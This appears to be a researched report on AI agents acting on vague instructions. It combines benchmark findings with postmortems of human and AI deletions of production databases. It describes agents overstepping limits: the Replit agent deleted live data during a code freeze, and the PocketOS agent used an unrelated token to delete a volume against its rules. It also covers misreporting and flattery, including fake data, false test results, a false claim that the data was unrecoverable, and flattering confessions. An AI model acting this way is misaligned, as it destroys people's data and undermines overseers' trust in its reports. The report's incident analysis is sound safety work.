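The combination with DeepSeek-v4 acted most often, in 83.0% of runs. It had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8%) and overstepping (46.3%). A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

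Each row of the next table averages over all the wordings on the other two axes.

| Wording | Runs in which agents acted | Safe success, if they acted | Wrong target, if they acted | Overscope, if they acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest intent | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest intent | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Clearest target | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
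| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all runs in which agents did the right thing and nothing more. It was about 48% with the clearest target and about 5% with the vaguest. Agents acted somewhat less often as the target grew vaguer, but they still acted in well over half of the runs.

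### Why a vague target is worse than a vague intent

When a user names an object but is vague about what she wants done with it, the object limits what she could mean. If she says a branch is "hanging around", the agent can look up whether it has been merged, and there are only a few things anyone would want done to a merged branch. The agent then chooses among them using a convention learned in training. Vague intent still reduced safe success, but much less than a vague target did.

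If the user doesn't identify the object, an agent can't use conventions to work out which branch she means, because that is specific to her situation. It can find candidates by inspecting the repository, but both login branches date from March, so the dates don't show which one she means. According to the session logs, agents in this position inferred a plausible object from what was nearby and acted on it without confirming. Ji and colleagues conclude that the agents used their tools competently and lacked only the information about which object the command referred to.

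Overscope rates also depended on the kind of system the agent was working on. They ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs in seven of the benchmark's nine kinds of system, but reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Deleting the wrong branch leaves the others intact, but live systems are more often run through shared settings. For example, an agent trying to silence a noisy alert from a test server may edit a rule that also covers production, and so silence an alarm that somebody depends on.

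### Why a warning of danger prompts no question

A careful employee considers both how likely she is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The agents gave some weight to the likelihood but almost none to the harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

Agents asked the user more often as the target became vaguer. The pattern was less regular for vague intent. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest. Its rate rose only from 42.0% on contained systems to 47.1% on shared ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of two branches to delete, while a very vague intent does not. Danger does not correspond to any missing fact, so it does not prompt a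 question.

The explanation fits the figures, but the experiment did not test it separately. Acting on a shared system is sometimes correct. If the user has named the branch and clearly wants it gone, the agent should delete it in the shared repository too. An agent's indifference to danger matters most when the target is also vague, and the averages over all wordings do not isolate those cases. The two levels of blast radius may also have been too similar to have much effect.

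How often agents asked the user a question depended heavily on the model. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness mattered too. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after writing a plan or reporting a trial run. Ji and colleagues think the model behaved differently in the two harnesses because Codex gives it an explicit tool for asking the user.

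### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The study's most obvious limitation is that all three models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and two of them, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small. The agents also worked without the approval step that many companies require, and had no colleagues or old messages that might have revealed which object the user meant. Ji and colleagues therefore do not present their rates as a forecast of incidents in companies where people approve actions.

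Each task has only one correct action, so the scoring may penalize a defensible alternative. Tools such as Git, which manages branches, were real, but services too heavy to run in a test container were imitations. These included the programs that control deployments, one of the areas where agents did worst. The 77.2% figure also needs caution because the task list shows seven infrastructure families, while the discussion of limitations mentions three.

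The published figures for Haiku in OpenCode are also inconsistent. Safe successes, oversteps and runs with no relevant action should by definition add up to 100%, but they add up to almost 117%. The error seems to be in the column for runs with no action, because the other figures agree with the separately reported action rates.

### Whether newer models still guess

Stronger models can still break rules that nobody mentions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving constraints vague or unstated lowered task completion by 2 percentage points and compliance by 73 points across five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. No study has rerun UnderSpecBench on the strongest models of late 2026, but *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a closely related problem, where a description fits two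 records.

In a typical task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, assuming there is only one. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and the philosopher David Lewis observed that listeners supply a missing one "provided that nobody objects". Zhao and colleagues treat a search result as a possible objection. They say an agent may act only if, for every claim behind the action, what the agent has seen shows that the claim is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

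The first condition can be stated exactly. An agent's observations establish a claim if it is true in every situation consistent with them, refute it if it is true in none, and otherwise leave it open. For example, if a search stops after returning one reservation, the claim that there is only one remains open, because the result would look the same if there were a second.

The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind and varied what the search returned. Cancelling was never justified when two reservations matched.

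| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents: runs in which they acted | Three newest models: runs in which they acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both | 20% | 0% |

When the search count included the second reservation, the newest models always looked it up and then cancelled neither one. This is a large improvement on the earlier agents, most of which could report the count when asked about it separately but often acted anyway. Greater reasoning effort had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort.

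When the search gave no sign of a second reservation, however, the newest models cancelled the one they saw nearly every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that better judgment could not have changed this. If every lookup available to the agent returns the same results whether there is one matching record or two, the agent has the same text to work from in both cases until it asks a question, so it is equally likely to act in both. Telling it to be careful will make it equally careful in both, even when there is only one record and caution is unnecessary. If the lookups give slightly different results, the two probabilities of acting can differ by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have between the two cases.

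The proof also applies to the database example. If nothing the agent can read shows that the invoicing job uses the old database, a newer model has no more reason to stop than an older one.

A user's statements can make the gap easier or harder to notice. In another set of tasks, users asked agents to delete or deactivate something that still had another item attached to it, such as a folder containing a file. When the user wrongly said that nothing was attached, 27 earlier agents went ahead in 28% of runs, down from 67% without the statement. The agents compared the statement with the record and found the contradiction. But when the user added "there is only one" to a request like the one about Sophia Silva, 18 earlier agents went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65%, even though the search had found two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims about the record they were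 about to change but accepted claims about other records without checking.

The same researchers also tested the problem in a simulated online shop. They modified a customer service benchmark so that two customers shared a name and postal code. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong person, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Returning both customers reduced these errors, but agents then often revealed one customer's details to the other. When the tool instead required the customer's street before returning any account, agents never exposed or changed the wrong account, and they completed about as many tasks as they did without the second customer. This assumed that customers knew their street and gave it truthfully.

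## Human engineers who mistook production for a test or replica system

Engineers destroyed live databases by mistake long before AI agents could. Several companies have published accounts of such accidents. In some of them, the person responsible knew the systems very well, which suggests that missing knowledge about the organization is not the only cause.

### GitLab's database, 31 January 2017

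GitLab runs GitLab.com, a service where developers store code and discuss changes to it. In January 2017 a single server, db1.cluster.gitlab.com, handled all the load on its database. A second server, db2.cluster.gitlab.com, held a replica and would take over if the first one failed. The times below are in UTC and come from GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

At about 17:20 an engineer copied the production database into staging. He wanted to test a way of spreading the load over several servers, and the previous night's automatic copy was too old for that.

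At about 19:00 the load on the database rose sharply. GitLab suspected spam. It later found that part of the load came from a background job deleting a GitLab employee's account and data, because a troll had reported the employee for abuse.

By 23:00 the replica, db2, could no longer catch up with db1, the primary server that accepted changes. A replica stays current by reading the primary's log of changes, and db1 had already discarded parts of the log that db2 still needed. The fix was to empty db2's data directory and copy everything from db1 again with a tool called pg_basebackup.

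An engineer did this, but the tool hung and printed nothing useful. After a few more tries it reported that the primary had too few connections available for replication. The engineers raised that limit from 3 to 32. The database then would not restart until they also cut its general connection limit from 8,000 to 2,000, and the tool still hung.

It mattered that the engineers working that evening didn't know pg_basebackup normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. Another engineer knew this but wasn't around, and neither GitLab's internal instructions nor the tool's official documentation explained it clearly. At about 23:30 one of the engineers working guessed that the earlier attempts had left files behind in the directory on db2 and decided to empty it again, but he ran the command on db1.

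He noticed within a second or two and stopped it. According to GitLab's first published account, about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

### Why the backups did not help

GitLab had four ways of getting data back, and only one of them worked that night:

- The replica on db2 was empty, because the engineers had wiped it on purpose half an hour earlier.
- A daily job was supposed to export the database to Amazon's storage service, but the storage was empty. The export program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error every time. The job sent error messages by email, and the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
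- Microsoft's cloud, where GitLab ran its servers, could take snapshots of whole disks. Nobody had switched this on for the database servers, since staff assumed that the other backups were enough.
- Staging held copies of production. The automatic one was almost 24 hours old, and the one the engineer had made at 17:20 was six hours old.

GitLab restored the database from the six-hour-old copy. Staging used cheap, slow disks, so copying the data back took about 18 hours. GitLab lost all the changes users had made in the database after 17:20, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

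### What the engineer knew

The engineer who typed the command was experienced. GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017), which uses the company's public name for him, reports that he had just qualified for promotion to senior developer when the accident happened. GitLab promoted him anyway. His manager wrote that he had led the work on performance for a year and had upgraded the company's database to version 9.6 on his own without a glitch.

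The engineer must have known that db1 was the primary, and he was right that emptying the directory on db2 would do no harm. His only mistake was thinking he was typing on db2 when he was on db1.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguishes a *mistake*, in which someone forms the wrong intention, from a *slip*, in which the intention is right but the action goes wrong. Skilled people are especially prone to slips because they pay little attention to practised actions. One type of slip is the *mode error*, in which a user is wrong about which state a device is in, so an action has a different effect from the one they intended. A common example is typing a sentence into a text editor that is in command mode.

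In a terminal connected to a remote server, the command that empties a directory is the same on db1 and db2, and only the directory's contents differ. The repair required work on both machines, since the connection limits belonged to the primary and the copying ran on the replica. The only cue on the screen to which machine was in use was probably the server's name, which differed by one digit.

Tiredness may have played a part. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists it among the causes, but GitLab's own analysis does not. GitLab used the "5 Whys" method, in which investigators ask why something happened, then why its cause happened, and so on. They traced the deleted directory back to the stopped replication, the load, and finally the troll's report. GitLab never asked why the engineer was on the wrong server, which is the most important question for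 learning how people lose track of a system.

Brent Ozar's *Brace Yourself for These 9 Database Horror Stories* includes a similar but smaller case, which a reader told to Ozar, a database consultant. The reader had written a script to clear his test data. After a demonstration, some executives asked how many rows of production data a new feature would affect, so he connected his tools to production and counted them. He then decided to reset his test data and ran the script while still connected to production. He realised his mistake when the script took much longer than usual. The story is unverified, but it describes a textbook mode error.

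A better wiki would not have helped in either case. Each man knew the general fact but was wrong about the current state of his own session. This is close to Li and Zhao's runtime-value gap, except that both men thought they knew the value.

### When the wrong address looks right

A server's name or address can also mislead someone who does read it. In *Accidentally deleting a prod DB* (2023), a developer describes setting up port forwarding, which passes connections made to one machine on to another. While it ran, anything he sent to the usual database port on his own computer went to the production database. Developers conventionally treat "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, as a safe place to experiment, so reading the address carefully would have made him more confident that he was not touching production.

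He had also set up his local database by copying the production configuration, including the user name and password, which he had meant to change later. If the passwords had been different, production would have refused the connection and he would have seen an error. The invented company's server with "staging" in its name could lead to the same kind of mistake.

### Test programs with production credentials

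Other accidents happened without anyone typing a destructive command. Programs that test software often clear their database before each run so that every test starts from the same data. This is harmless as long as the program connects to a test database.

In 2010 an engineer at GitHub, another service that stores code, was upgrading its automated testing system. As GitHub's *Today's Outage* explains, a configuration error sent the tests to production, where they destroyed the database and created a new one. The engineer presumably believed the new configuration still pointed to the test environment. Because the tests were doing what they always did, nothing would have alerted him to the mistake before the deletion. GitHub restored a backup, which was slow because one table was very large, and planned to isolate its test environment from production.

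DigitalOcean, a company that rents out virtual servers, had almost the same accident seven years later. On 5 April 2017, its staff received alerts at 10:24 a.m. and found within three minutes that their main database was gone. DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017) attributes this to an engineer's configuration error, which gave an automated test process the production credentials. The company did not describe what the engineer believed, but the engineer is very unlikely to have meant the test to use the live database. Production accepted the login because the credentials were genuine, so there was no login failure to reveal the error.

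DigitalOcean lost no data because the deletion had not yet reached its time-delayed replica, which applies changes only after a set interval. Customers could not create or manage servers for four hours and 56 minutes, and staff spent most of that time copying the data back. The company said it would drastically reduce access to the primary database for certain actions and speed up the network between its database servers.

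Travis CI, whose business was running other companies' tests, lost the contents of its production tables on 13 March 2018. According to the central sentence of the postmortem by Konstantin Haase of Travis CI, quoted in SRE Weekly, a newsletter about keeping online services running, somebody accidentally ran a query against the production database at 12:04 UTC that truncated all tables, deleting every row. "Accidentally" suggests that the person meant to run the query elsewhere. The quoted sentence doesn't include where they thought they were connected, what might have warned them or what the company changed, so the case adds little beyond an example from a company that specialized in tests.

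### The first-day account

The most widely read story of this kind is also the least certain, because no one has confirmed it. In June 2017 an anonymous Reddit user described losing a job as a junior developer on the first day. Quartz's *The tech world is rallying around a young developer* adds that it was the user's first salaried job after college. The Register's *First-day-on-the-job dev* (2017) asked readers to help identify the company, which supposedly had over 100 staff and more than 40 developers.

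According to the post, the new developer received a document on setting up a computer for work. One step was to run a script that created a personal test database and printed its address, user name and password. The developer was supposed to copy those values into a settings file, but instead copied the document's example values, which belonged to the production database. The tests then added fake data and cleared the existing data between runs. About half an hour passed before anyone worked out what had happened.

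Evil HR Lady's *The Worst First Day of Work, Ever* (2017), a post on a personnel management blog, presents the incident as a person destroying a database while following instructions. By the developer's own account, though, the instructions were to use the values from the script, and the developer copied the ones on the page instead. This easy mistake would have been harmless if the page hadn't contained a live password. The developer didn't know that it did, but others at the company could have, because somebody had written it there.

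Only the data itself could have shown the developer that this was the production database. A database created a minute earlier would have held only test records, and this one held the company's. But a newcomer has no reason to look at the data and doesn't yet know what the company's data looks like. The post mentions only that the chief technology officer told the developer to leave and never come back, and that the legal department would get involved, neither of which would have removed the password from the document.

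### Latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason separated *active failures*, the errors of the person at the controls, from *latent conditions*, the weaknesses that designers and managers built into a system earlier. Latent conditions can go unnoticed for years until an active failure coincides with them. The password in the setup document is one example. GitLab had several, including the export that had been failing unnoticed. GitLab said nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

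Latent conditions can also make a correct belief false. The University of Cambridge runs its own copy of GitLab for staff and students. On Friday 29 March 2019 its engineers were rehearsing disaster recovery, which involved restoring the latest backup to a test system. University of Cambridge's *Data loss incident* (2019), published that day, reports that the backup was restored to production instead. The backup dated from about midnight, so users lost everything they had done on Friday.

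According to the University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report*, this happened because a programming error had changed the default target of the restore procedure from "test" to "production". Anyone who had learned that the procedure restored to the test system by default was relying on out-of-date knowledge.

The engineers also had warnings, because the site became slow and returned errors while the restore was running. Experienced people can readily explain most odd symptoms, and the engineers wrongly attributed these to an unrelated surge in load that afternoon. Some of their colleagues were away at a community event, and those who remained were handling both the surge and the rehearsal.

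### What GitLab changed

GitLab planned 15 improvements. Most concerned recovery, such as taking hourly snapshots of production, monitoring backups, automatically testing backups by restoring them, and assigning an owner for data durability. One addressed the mistake directly. It would change the prompt on every server to show engineers more clearly which server and environment they were in.

The company decided not to block engineers from running dangerous commands. It argued that a safer version of the delete command would not protect against a corrupted disk or the many other ways to lose data, and it preferred an environment in which people can make mistakes and recover quickly. That is a good argument for backups but a weaker one against restrictions, since a company can have both.

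The problem came back in a milder form on 7 January 2019, when a GitLab engineer was trying out a maintenance operation intended for staging and an erroneous command also reached 33 production servers. GitLab's *2019-01-07 Read-Only Mount* (2019) describes how the servers' disks became read-only, which caused a short outage until staff restarted the machines. A clearer command prompt helps someone who is typing on the wrong server, but it helps much less when someone is sending one command to a whole list of servers.

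### Where agents differ

Ji and colleagues based the destructive data tasks in their benchmark on GitLab's deletion, and they describe incidents in which someone changed the wrong database directory as failures of underspecified instructions. GitLab's deletion only loosely fits that description, because nobody gave team-member-1 a vague instruction. He chose the right target himself but deleted the wrong directory. The agents in the benchmark mostly resemble the first-day developer, who did not know which of two sets of values was dangerous.

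An agent can also make the other kind of error, in which it has the right information but its session is in the wrong mode. Suppose its context file correctly states that db1 is the primary and db2 the replica. Forty tool calls ago, the agent connected to db1 to read a setting, and the harness has kept that connection open. A delete command meant for db2 would then run on db1.

An agent's speed matters less during the deletion itself than before it, when someone could still step in. The engineer at GitLab reacted in a second or two and had already lost nearly everything. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer reports that an AI agent deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds. Before the GitLab deletion, engineers spent half an hour puzzling over a tool that hung, and a colleague who knew the tool could have ended the episode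 with one remark if he had been there. An agent might go through the same guesses in two minutes, with nobody watching.

The number of sessions matters more. Suppose one reader in 500 copies the wrong values from a setup document like the one in the Reddit post. A company that hires ten developers a year would have this accident once every 50 years, on average. If it also ran 50 agent sessions a day that followed the document, and agents made the mistake equally often, they would cause the accident once every ten days. Agents may make this mistake less often than tired people do, but their errors are less independent. Richter and Papadakis found that a model can settle on the same wrong reading every time. If that happened here, the first session would do the damage and the others would repeat it.

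An unfamiliar prompt, a script that runs too long or a table with far too many rows can also sometimes make an engineer sense that something is wrong and stop before they can say why. This feeling is a weak safeguard, because people easily explain it away, as the Cambridge case shows, and at GitLab it came too late. But an agent doesn't have it in the same form. It can react only to text in its context window, and many harnesses return a command's output without the prompt a person would see. An agent working through such a harness would not see GitLab's clearer prompts and would have to ask the server for its name.

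## AI agents that damaged live systems and the facts they lacked

Four widely reported accidents between July 2025 and April 2026 involved AI agents with access to live systems. Most accounts come from people with a stake in the story, either owners who lost data or companies that sold the tools, and some conflict. Three of the accidents were still reported in enough detail to reconstruct what the agent was doing, what it could see and which fact might have changed its next step.

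### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, posted about the platform as he tested it. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, which describes the previous day. He had gone back to work even though the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". By evening he and the agent had rewritten the core pages of his application, and then the agent deleted the production database.

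Replit's agent had a connection to live data and as much of the conversation as the harness still supplied. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from production and that this should never be possible. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Replit then announced it would separate development databases from production ones.

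Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and false test results.

The agent told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that he seemed to believe it, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that returns an application, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Dhaka Stream quotes Masad as saying that Replit had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click. The rollback worked. The agent apparently made this secondary error simply because it didn't consult the guide.

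### Why a freeze declared in a chat is fragile

In a human team, a release manager or head of operations usually announces a freeze on changes days ahead, giving its start and end dates and a person to ask about exceptions. Someone puts the dates in the shared calendar and the team's chat channel. Reviewers stop approving changes, and whoever runs the release system may switch it off until the freeze ends. An engineer who forgets the freeze will probably still run into one of these safeguards or a colleague who asks what he is doing.

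Lemkin seems to have been working alone with the agent, so his code freeze existed only as instructions in a chat. Nobody else could refuse a change, the agent had no calendar of freezes to check, and the live database still accepted its commands.

The conversation that contained the freeze instruction also contained requests for changes. On the day of the deletion, the agent spent part of its time rewriting core pages at Lemkin's request, and at another point it was supposed to change nothing. Human teams rarely start and stop a freeze within a day. An agent in this position has to work out from the order of messages whether the last "stop" still applies, and a later request to fix something can look like permission to resume.

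It can also be unclear what a "freeze" covers. Many engineers would take a code freeze to cover changes to the software, and some would still reset a test database during one. Lemkin presumably used the phrase "code and action freeze" to rule that out.

Finally, the harness may drop a freeze between one chat and the next. On the same day, as Geeks Around Globe also records, Lemkin complained that he couldn't get the agent to respect a freeze for "more than a chat or two", even with a fuller prompt from Claude, another company's model. His complaint fits equally well whether the harness dropped the freeze or the agent ignored it, and telling which happened would require the session log. He had told the agent about the freeze more than once, so this is a poor example of an agent that nobody had informed.

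### PocketOS, April 2026

The nine-second deletion that Jer Crane described under the username lifeof_jer happened at PocketOS, the small company he founded. Car rental firms use its software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Crane had Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in staging. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts software and databases.

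According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key was not the one the system expected, and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send one deletion request with the volume's ID, and Railway deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and the backups that Crane could see.

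The agent disregarded at least one rule against this. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted an instruction never to guess and another never to run destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked. The second rule does not literally cover a request to a storage provider, although a person would see that the same reasoning applies. Crane's own project rules seem to have been broader. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* shows him scrolling through the file and reports that it directly banned destructive commands the user had not requested.

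### What PocketOS got back

Crane's first post and the later reports conflict because they describe different days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that his newest usable backup was three months old and that Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything more. He had restored that backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and his customers had no record of the bookings, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

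By Monday, 27 April, Railway had recovered the database. Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had just told him so, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) and Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) report. Crane's post doesn't say how much of the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware calls the recovery apparently complete, and Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is back "with all their data". Stories that describe three months of bookings as permanently lost are therefore out of date, although PocketOS's customers did go without them for a weekend.

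Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. But according to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" in another location, whether or not a customer sets up any.

Other customers could not count on such a recovery. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had reported in *Postgress volume lost* using the same type of request and deleting the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers then had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they had made it in the dashboard. Railway extended this period to API requests after the PocketOS incident.

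### What the agent did not know about the volume

The agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared between environments. Railway's own material partly contradicts this explanation. According to Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, each environment has its own volumes and data. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, a Railway employee gave the same answer to serendipity-sws, a customer worried about this kind of accident. If that was true for PocketOS in April, deleting a staging volume could not have affected production, and the agent must have picked the wrong volume.

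Code that Abdelwahab published on Railway's blog, however, gives some support to the agent's explanation. It looks up the storage to delete by volume ID and environment ID, which suggests that one volume ID can refer to separate storage in several environments. The agent's request contained only a volume ID. If the older version of the deletion command acted on every environment with that ID, the agent's explanation would be correct. In its account of the incident, Railway says only that the agent deleted a production volume, so it remains unclear whether the explanation is correct.

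In both versions, the decisive fact was that the deletion would reach production data, and the agent didn't look it up. The information was in Railway's systems, and the agent could probably have found it there or at least read the documentation. It seems to have relied on the convention that nothing in staging matters much.

Crane himself didn't know that the token for web domains could delete storage. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment, resource or operation. Abdelwahab replied that customers can limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Crane seems to be right about operations, since none of the token types Abdelwahab lists would allow only changes to domains.

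### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, his account of losing its course platform, is the most detailed of the four, and he blames himself. He teaches Terraform, the tool that caused the damage, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him.

Engineers use Terraform to describe the servers, networks and databases they want, and the tool then creates them. It keeps a *state file* that lists the real resources it manages. The command *terraform destroy* deletes everything on that list and nothing else.

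On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website for a different project to AWS, Amazon's cloud. He told the agent to add the site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure and began to create all of it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked the agent why it was so long, got a correct answer and stopped the process. Some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to identify them with Amazon's command-line tool. He wanted to delete only the duplicates.

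While the agent worked on this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said that it couldn't finish the clean-up its current way and would run *terraform destroy*, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead.

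The argument would have been sound before the swap, but afterward the command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results. Grigorev paid for a higher level of Amazon support, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see. About 24 hours after the deletion, they restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

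The deletion happened because the old state file was restored while both Grigorev and the agent still assumed it was missing. Their plan, like the GitLab engineer's, would have been sound if the situation had not changed. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates.

The agent needed to know that the state file now listed the live platform. It had just handled that file, so the fact was available, but it most likely ran the deletion command without checking what the file listed. Terraform normally prints what it is about to delete and waits for a yes. In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, an option that skips the wait. If the list still appeared in the session, the agent had the fact in its context window and went ahead.

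Asking Grigorev would probably not have helped. The agent announced what it was going to do, and he read the message and agreed with the reasoning because he had the same false belief.

### The AWS outage and Kiro, December 2025

The fourth case is the hardest to assess because Amazon denies that AI caused it. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to two outages at AWS. According to Reuters' summary of the report, one was a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to manage costs. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* adds that the newspaper relied on four sources, one of whom said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

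Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied that the second outage happened. The region was one of its two in China, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before acting by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

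Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts overlap more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Amazon does not claim in its statements that a person typed the deletion, and the remark about Kiro's default settings would be irrelevant if nobody had been using Kiro. Excess permissions explain why the change went through, but not why an agent would rebuild an environment to solve a problem that may have had a smaller fix. However, the newspaper's sources are anonymous, and the public record does not include the task the engineers set or the text in Kiro's context window.

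For that reason nobody outside Amazon can assign this case to one of the four states. Kiro may not have known that the environment served customers, since deleting and recreating a disposable test copy is ordinary practice, but that is a guess. The only missing fact the statements establish is one a person lacked, since somebody at Amazon expected the engineer's role to have less access than it did.

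### What an agent's confession is worth

The PocketOS agent's explanation became famous as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, among other faults, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing". The explanation reads like a witness statement, and several conclusions people draw about the case depend on it.

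A language model writes an explanation of an agent's actions the way it writes any other text, from its training and whatever is in its context window. If the window still contains the commands the agent ran and the rules it was given, the explanation may summarize them accurately. But the window has no record of the computation that led to one command instead of another, so when asked for a reason, the model produces a plausible one. A commenter quoted in ServiceNow's article similarly says that people who ask an agent why it did something misunderstand how the agent works.

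Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze, and it said yes. The question already contained everything the agent admitted to, so the answer is no evidence that the freeze was in its context window when it deleted the database. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A person might describe such a mistake that way, but the word doesn't help an investigator explain a language model's behavior.

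Developers also train models to be agreeable, so a model is likely to apologize to an angry user. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* interprets the PocketOS text this way, and Live Science notes that earlier studies found agents flattering users.

Some of these statements can be checked against other evidence, with mixed results. The Replit agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable was false. At PocketOS, the deletion request and the rules file exist independently of the agent's account, and Crane showed the token, the rules and the session log to ServiceNow's interviewer. The agent's claim to have violated every principle is an exaggeration if one of them was about git. Its most important claim, that it assumed the deletion would affect only staging, is the hardest to verify. The evidence for that claim would be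 much stronger if the agent had written down the assumption before sending the request, as some models do when a harness records their reasoning.

ServiceNow's interviewer also asked Crane whether the explanation came from the original session or a new one. In a new session, the agent would have had only the project's files and Crane's description of the events, so it could have explained them no better than an outsider. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution about the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

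An investigator who has the session log can learn more from it than from asking the agent. The log shows what the agent read before the deletion, including whether it listed the volumes or opened Railway's documentation. The investigator could also restart the session from just before the deletion, in a copy of the system, and run it many times, adding a line to the context in half of the runs to state that the volume serves production. If the agent deleted the volume often without the line and rarely with it, the missing fact mattered. The investigator could test a rule that the agent seemed to ignore in the same way, by moving it closer to the end of the context or rewording it to cover storage as well as git. These tests would not show what happened inside the model on 24 April, but they would measure what the agent's behavior depends on, which a company needs to know before running it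 again.

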